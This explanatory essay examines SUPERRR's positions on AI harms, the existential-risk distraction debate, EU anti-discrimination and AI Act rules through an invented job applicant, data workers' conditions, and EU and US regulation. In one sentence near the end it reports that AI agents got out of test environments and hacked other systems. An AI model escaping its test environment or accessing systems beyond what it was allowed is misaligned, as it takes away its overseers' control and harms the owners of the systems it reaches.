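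The researchers randomly assigned participants to read either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate risks and a third about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content. Afterwards, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

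Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms, which should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people, rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In all the groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

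In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, one or two stray results are to be expected. They conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair, although the results do not rule out a small effect.

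The experiments show much less about politics. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could be very worried about both, whereas a minister with one free hour or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years, and none of the participants was chosen for having influence over policy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, regulation and the choice of experts.

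Existential risk has clearly gained a place in institutions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions the international summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a California bill aimed largely at existential risks. The paper challenges one of the main arguments for existential risk and says that so much political interest needs a correspondingly strong case. These examples show that one subject gained attention, but showing crowding out would require evidence that another lost it. Work on discrimination lost nothing if the donors behind the $600 million would never have funded it.

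Swoboda and colleagues looked for such losses and found none. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that found steady or growing public interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, and continued funding for organisations that work on it.

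This evidence is suggestive at best. A bill can take up months of legislators' time even if the governor vetoes it, and funding for AI ethics might have grown faster without the competition. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some distraction and that some measures help with only one kind of risk. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to keep a system under human control. So the crowding-out claim fails for the public, as far as anyone has tested it, and remains unproven for governments and funders.

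### Remedies for both

Many safety researchers reply that people do not have to choose between the two concerns. Swoboda and colleagues think that regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does can make other threats to humanity worse, so present harms matter even to someone who cares only about human survival. An outside inspector with access to a model could look for both discriminatory answers and attempts to get around human supervision, and a duty to report accidents would also cover both.

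In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that AlgorithmWatch, an organisation with concerns close to SUPERRR's, takes both current and long-term risks seriously. They object to extreme positions about superintelligence, which they believe weaken the analysis and get in the way of effective rules. They can therefore reject particular scenarios without dismissing every long-term worry. SUPERRR could adopt the same position without giving up anything it says about labour, discrimination or power.

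A November 2026 lawsuit brings the two concerns together. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

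In this suit, talk of extinction draws attention towards the companies that hold power. Their opponents now use warnings that may once have impressed investors. Whether this strategy works depends on the court, but even a victory would do little about the harm that existing systems cause. If the companies stopped developing new models, an employer could still use a biased program, and data workers could still be moderating violent content for low pay.

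## Her proposals for law and public decision-making

In her early 2025 interview with BMZ Digital.Global, Lindinger made proposals for dealing with both biased programs and badly paid data workers' conditions, mostly in a sentence or two each. Asked where the world should start with regulating AI, she said "I wish I had the answer!" She then suggested gathering data on where AI could do great harm, either because it affects many people or because it affects people who already experience discrimination.

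Lindinger said that discrimination by AI is "not an ethical problem, but a breach of fundamental rights". She said developers could conceivably be required to disclose their training data, for example to auditors, and proposed compulsory audits in contexts where discrimination is common. She also said people must always be able to object to an automated decision with reasonable effort, or have an organisation do so for them. She doubts that any system will ever be entirely free of discrimination, so she wants to make discrimination as difficult as possible and help people assert their rights when it happens.

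### What the law offers a rejected applicant

German and EU law already contain some version of nearly every proposal on this list. An invented example shows how far these laws go. Leyla, an accountant in Hanover, applies for a job she is well qualified for. The company ranks applicants with a program trained on its past hiring decisions, and she receives a rejection within the hour. She suspects that her Turkish name counted against her.

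Lindinger would look at a case like this first, and EU legislators made a similar choice in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which sorts systems by risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, along with credit scoring and the scoring of exams. Makers of high-risk systems will have to register them in an EU database, which would supply part of the data Lindinger wants. But private employers do not have to register their use of these systems, so the database will be a better guide to which products exist than to where they do harm.

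Treating the rejection as a legal matter helps Leyla because a company must obey the law, even if it writes its own ethics guidelines. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, which Lindinger mentions, forbids employers to reject people because of their ethnic origin, sex, age, disability, religion or sexual identity, whether a manager or a program makes the selection. If Leyla can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Lindinger's phrase "fundamental rights" is slightly imprecise here, since the rights in Germany's constitution mainly bind the state and Leyla would rely on the Equal Treatment Act against a private company.

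Those facts are hard to find. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Galina Meister, a rejected job applicant in Germany, had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count against the employer.

Disclosing training data could close this gap. If an auditor could see that the company had rarely hired people with Turkish names, Leyla would have evidence for her suspicion. Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias and document it for the authorities, but they will not have to show it to applicants. Companies that offer general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, already have to publish a summary of their training data, but Leyla could learn nothing about hiring in Hanover from a summary of web text.

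An audit could help Leyla even without the data. An auditor could feed the program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings. The AI Act requires a check of hiring software before it goes on sale, but the maker can do the check itself. Lindinger did not say who should do the audits she proposes, though this matters a great deal for Leyla.

Her right to object comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where such decisions are legal, the person can usually demand that a human review the case. An employer might try to avoid this by having someone approve the program's list. The Court of Justice made that harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that a score itself counts as an automated decision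 if the recipient relies on it heavily.

Leyla can also authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a data protection authority on her behalf. Under the Equal Treatment Act, an anti-discrimination association can support her at a court hearing, but she has to bring the claim herself. Lindinger wants it to be easier to hand over such disputes, because people who experience discrimination have less time, money and access to support.

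### The people who produce AI

Leyla's case concerns the use of AI. Lindinger told BMZ Digital.Global that regulators and critics concentrate on use, although production also looks "pretty bleak in many places". She said that preparing data and training models is often precarious or even traumatising work, and that companies often outsource it to poorer countries while the profits stay in industrialised ones. The AI Act has no rules on these workers' wages or working conditions.

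AI systems depend on *data work*, the human labour of labelling data, checking outputs and moderating content. A data worker might mark pedestrians in street scenes for a self-driving car, rate a chatbot's answers or remove videos of killings from a social network. Nobody knows how many people do this. In a list of questions to the German government about data workers' working conditions and mental health, the Left party cites a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million (Zerr, Meiser and colleagues, 2026, *Arbeitsbedingungen und psychischer Gesundheitsschutz von Datenarbeiterinnen und Datenarbeitern*). That estimate comes from a study of online gig work in general, so it probably includes many people who do other kinds of work.

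*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study conducted with a union of content moderators, found content moderation in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, with 17 major firms serving mostly North American and European clients. It also found insecure jobs and inadequate psychological support. Only 81 people answered the questionnaire, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of problems than to how common they are.

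Joan Kinyua, who chairs the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, described her eight years as a data labeller to a committee of the German Bundestag in April 2026. According to Zerr and colleagues, she often had no contract or health insurance, worked many unpaid hours and earned about 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month, roughly $250. Nobody explained what the work was for. Besides labelling data for self-driving cars, she had to look at surveillance footage and scenes of violence, and she developed panic attacks.

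SUPERRR has worked with such people since at least March 2023, when it helped organise a summit of content moderators in Berlin. More than 300 moderators in Germany signed the resulting manifesto, according to Foxglove's *Social media content moderators in Germany launch manifesto for change* (2023). In August 2024, SUPERRR, the Kenyan organisation Siasa Place and the German development agency GIZ brought data workers from both countries together in Nairobi.

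The eight demands in SUPERRR's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* come from the participants in Nairobi, not from Lindinger. The workers want the same standards for benefits and working conditions everywhere, and contracts that describe the work exactly. They want technology companies to employ them directly, so that client and subcontractor cannot blame each other. They want people who see disturbing material to have access to an independent mental health clinician at any hour, and support after they leave. They also demand freedom to form unions, recognition of data work as an occupation with its own certificates, and an end to non-disclosure agreements.

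Certificates matter because, as Kloiber told the Bundestag committee, many workers sign agreements forbidding them to talk about their work, so they cannot prove to another employer what they have done. The job then often does not help them advance their careers.

One danger is that better conditions in one country will push the work to another. In 2025, TikTok dismissed about 150 people from its content moderation department in Berlin. Zerr and colleagues write that the company handed the staff's work to outside contractors and to an AI system the staff had trained. The staff held the first strike at a social media platform in Germany, but lost their jobs. In *Data Work*, a review of her year as a fellow at SUPERRR, Melake suspects that most of the work will go to lower-paid and less protected people rather than to AI. She has no figures, but TikTok's use of contractors fits her suspicion.

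For this reason Kloiber, in *Care Work and Endurance*, looks to supply chain laws, which hold companies responsible for conditions at their suppliers abroad. It is unclear whether these laws apply to data work, and Zerr and colleagues asked the government in July 2026 whether they cover such digital services. Privacy law offers another route. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators’ Working Conditions*, used the GDPR to investigate conditions in Kenya and Nigeria, so an EU law can be useful to workers outside the EU.

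A new International Labour Organization treaty may go further. It covers both employed and self-employed platform workers, according to the German government's notice to parliament, *Mitteilung über eine angenommene Urkunde eines Übereinkommens der Internationalen Arbeitsorganisation* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Many data workers count as self-employed and therefore lack ordinary labour rights. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it.

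### From AI literacy to futures literacy

Employers and schools often respond to AI by calling for *AI literacy*, meaning enough knowledge of AI to judge it sensibly. Lindinger thinks this is unfair to individuals. In the HackerNoon interview, she said providers have an accountability problem that employees are supposed to make up for with AI literacy, which is "setting them up to lose". Leyla could take a course in machine learning and still not learn why the program ranked her low, because she lacks the information that the company and the software's maker have.

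Lindinger does not reject AI literacy altogether. She wants people to learn basic statistics and probability, and tools to carry labels showing what kind of automation they use and how much. EU law now covers part of this. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, a transparency rule for systems that generate content applies from 2 December 2026 even to certain systems on the market before August. But marking an AI-made picture falls well short of what Lindinger wants, because it does not help an employee understand how the office software filters applications.

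Lindinger would rather leave AI literacy to people who specialise in AI and have SUPERRR work on *futures literacy*. In *Futures Literacy for Civil Society*, Vasanta (2024) defines this for SUPERRR as the ability to imagine, anticipate and plan different futures. Lindinger wants people to ask whether they need a chatbot before they turn to AI literacy questions, such as how it works and when to trust it. She told HackerNoon that hardly anyone can imagine a future without AI at the moment, but added, "It doesn't have to be there. You can make the decision."

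SUPERRR tried this out in spring 2024 with twelve organisations, including Wikimedia, the AIDS charity Deutsche Aidshilfe and HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse. The pilot led to a set of exercises called the *Futures Literacy Toolkit*. In October 2025 SUPERRR also brought 55 people together to imagine better digital futures, for instance how to keep people safe from gender-based violence online without relying mainly on punishment. SUPERRR has not published evidence that such exercises change what organisations later do. The exercises also cannot fully replace knowledge of AI, because people can only refuse or contest a system if they know someone is using it on them.

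### AI in the public library

SUPERRR's library series began with the three January evenings in Pankow and grew to 14 sessions across Berlin. For the second evening, SUPERRR invited a former TikTok employee to discuss working conditions in the AI industry with Kloiber. On the third, Zara Rahman writes in distillations/constellations, she and Frederike Kaltheuner each spoke for about three minutes to some 50 people, and Kloiber then led a discussion. The organisers spoke German and avoided English jargon.

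Besides the visitor who had doubts about Anthropic's "constitution", several people told Rahman's group that people were turning to chatbots for therapy or to talk about their day. Rahman tentatively linked this to loneliness. Some visitors came to all three evenings and got to know each other, and at the end they asked, "where will I see you next week?" Rahman had not expected this, and came to think that bringing people together was valuable almost regardless of the topic.

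She admits that the audience was self-selected, so the evenings cannot show what Berliners in general think of AI. But they are evidence against the view, which Rahman heard from an acquaintance the next day, that the public cannot understand such a complex topic. SUPERRR writes in the introduction to the resulting zine that the strong public response "astonished" the organisers. One of the myths is that anyone who does not embrace AI will be left behind, and Lindinger complains about the same pressure.

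In her Publix essay, Kloiber counts more than 500 participants in the series, a small number in a city of well over three million, even if no one attended twice. She sees Europe's 68,000 libraries as a network that others could use. She also took the event to a librarians' conference in Amsterdam, where the room was packed.

### Does Europe water down its rules?

Kloiber went to libraries partly because she had lost faith in SUPERRR's former approach of addressing specialists and decision-makers. She writes for Publix that they had long been disillusioned. In her account, Europe negotiates rules for years, waters them down and finally abandons them under economic and political threats from the United States. She argues that if lobbying can sway the process so easily, change has to start elsewhere.

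The recent history of the AI Act partly supports her. In 2026 EU legislators amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. Leyla therefore has to wait another 16 months for them. The rules for AI inside regulated products will follow in August 2028.

European Parliament Research names late technical standards, rather than American threats, as a cause. Companies need these standards to show that they comply, and Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The legislators gave this delay as one of several reasons, so lobbying may also have played a part, but the delay would have been a problem even without pressure from Washington.

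*EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the AI research project ALFIE, points out that the same amendment also made the Act stricter in places. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. This ban took effect in December 2026 and protects children online, one of the subjects Lindinger considers neglected. Together with eight earlier bans, on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, it is the closest thing in EU law to the red lines in SUPERRR's feminist principles.

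Some critics think the legislators changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and believes they only give Brussels more time. If she is right, most of the duties Kloiber wants to keep have survived, and "sacrificed" is too strong a word for a delay. But the delay gives companies time to lobby for further cuts.

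Meanwhile, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, because AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Such investigations would be a serious use of the law, but they would not help Leyla or Kinyua.

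In the United States, companies made voluntary commitments to the government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'…* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

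This is faster than anything the EU has managed, and it includes outside auditors, which the AI Act does not require for hiring software. But the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. A company that breaks a voluntary promise may annoy the government and get bad publicity, but it can be fined for breaking the AI Act. Even a delayed law protects the public more than a promise does, if the authorities enforce it.

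### Can discussion and refusal change anything?

A library audience cannot amend the AI Act or inspect a hiring program, and SUPERRR has not explained how a good discussion in Pankow should lead to a binding decision. Kloiber's best answer is the resistance to data centres in the United States. She writes that local initiatives with support from across the political spectrum halted or delayed projects worth more than $60 billion within a few months in 2025.

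The figure combines projects that were stopped with projects that were only delayed, and a developer who gives up in one town can build in another. More importantly, local people can refuse a data centre the land, permits, electricity and water it needs, but they have no similar power over a model that a company trains elsewhere and sells online. Opposition to a data centre can also come too late. Kloiber herself cites a huge one in Amsterdam that is already under construction despite the city's overstretched power grid, and experts she mentions blame legal loopholes.

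SUPERRR still takes part in formal politics, though Kloiber's essay may suggest otherwise. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows that SUPERRR renewed its registration to lobby the Bundestag and the government in July 2026. In the same month, the Left party used Kloiber's and Kinyua's evidence in its 28 questions about data work. The government has to answer such questions but does not have to change any law. Still, this gives workers' experience a much clearer route to parliament than the library series has provided. In its review of 2025, SUPERRR responds to impatience by saying that real change often takes a generation or more.

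A second objection is that people who decline to use or discuss AI leave its design to the industry. SUPERRR replies that it published its own refusal so that others would see they had a choice. SUPERRR also does discuss AI, in 14 public sessions and in evidence to parliament, so that part of the objection fails. The objection is stronger when applied to building technology, because Rahman herself blames people's poor choices of technology partly on "the lack of viable alternatives aside from Big Tech", and refusal does not create any. Lindinger once directed a fund that paid people to build open-source tools, but neither her proposals for regulation nor the library series includes anything similar for AI.

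In German workplaces, works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff, can refuse some systems and help design others. In questions that the Bundesregierung (2026) answered in April, members of parliament cite the railway company Deutsche Bahn, where experts and the works council cooperated on software that supports decisions. They write that this reduced mental strain and brought economic benefits. German employers also need their works council's consent to guidelines for selecting new staff, including guidelines that AI helped to write. If Leyla's prospective employer has a works council, the council may have been able to stop the program from ranking applicants.
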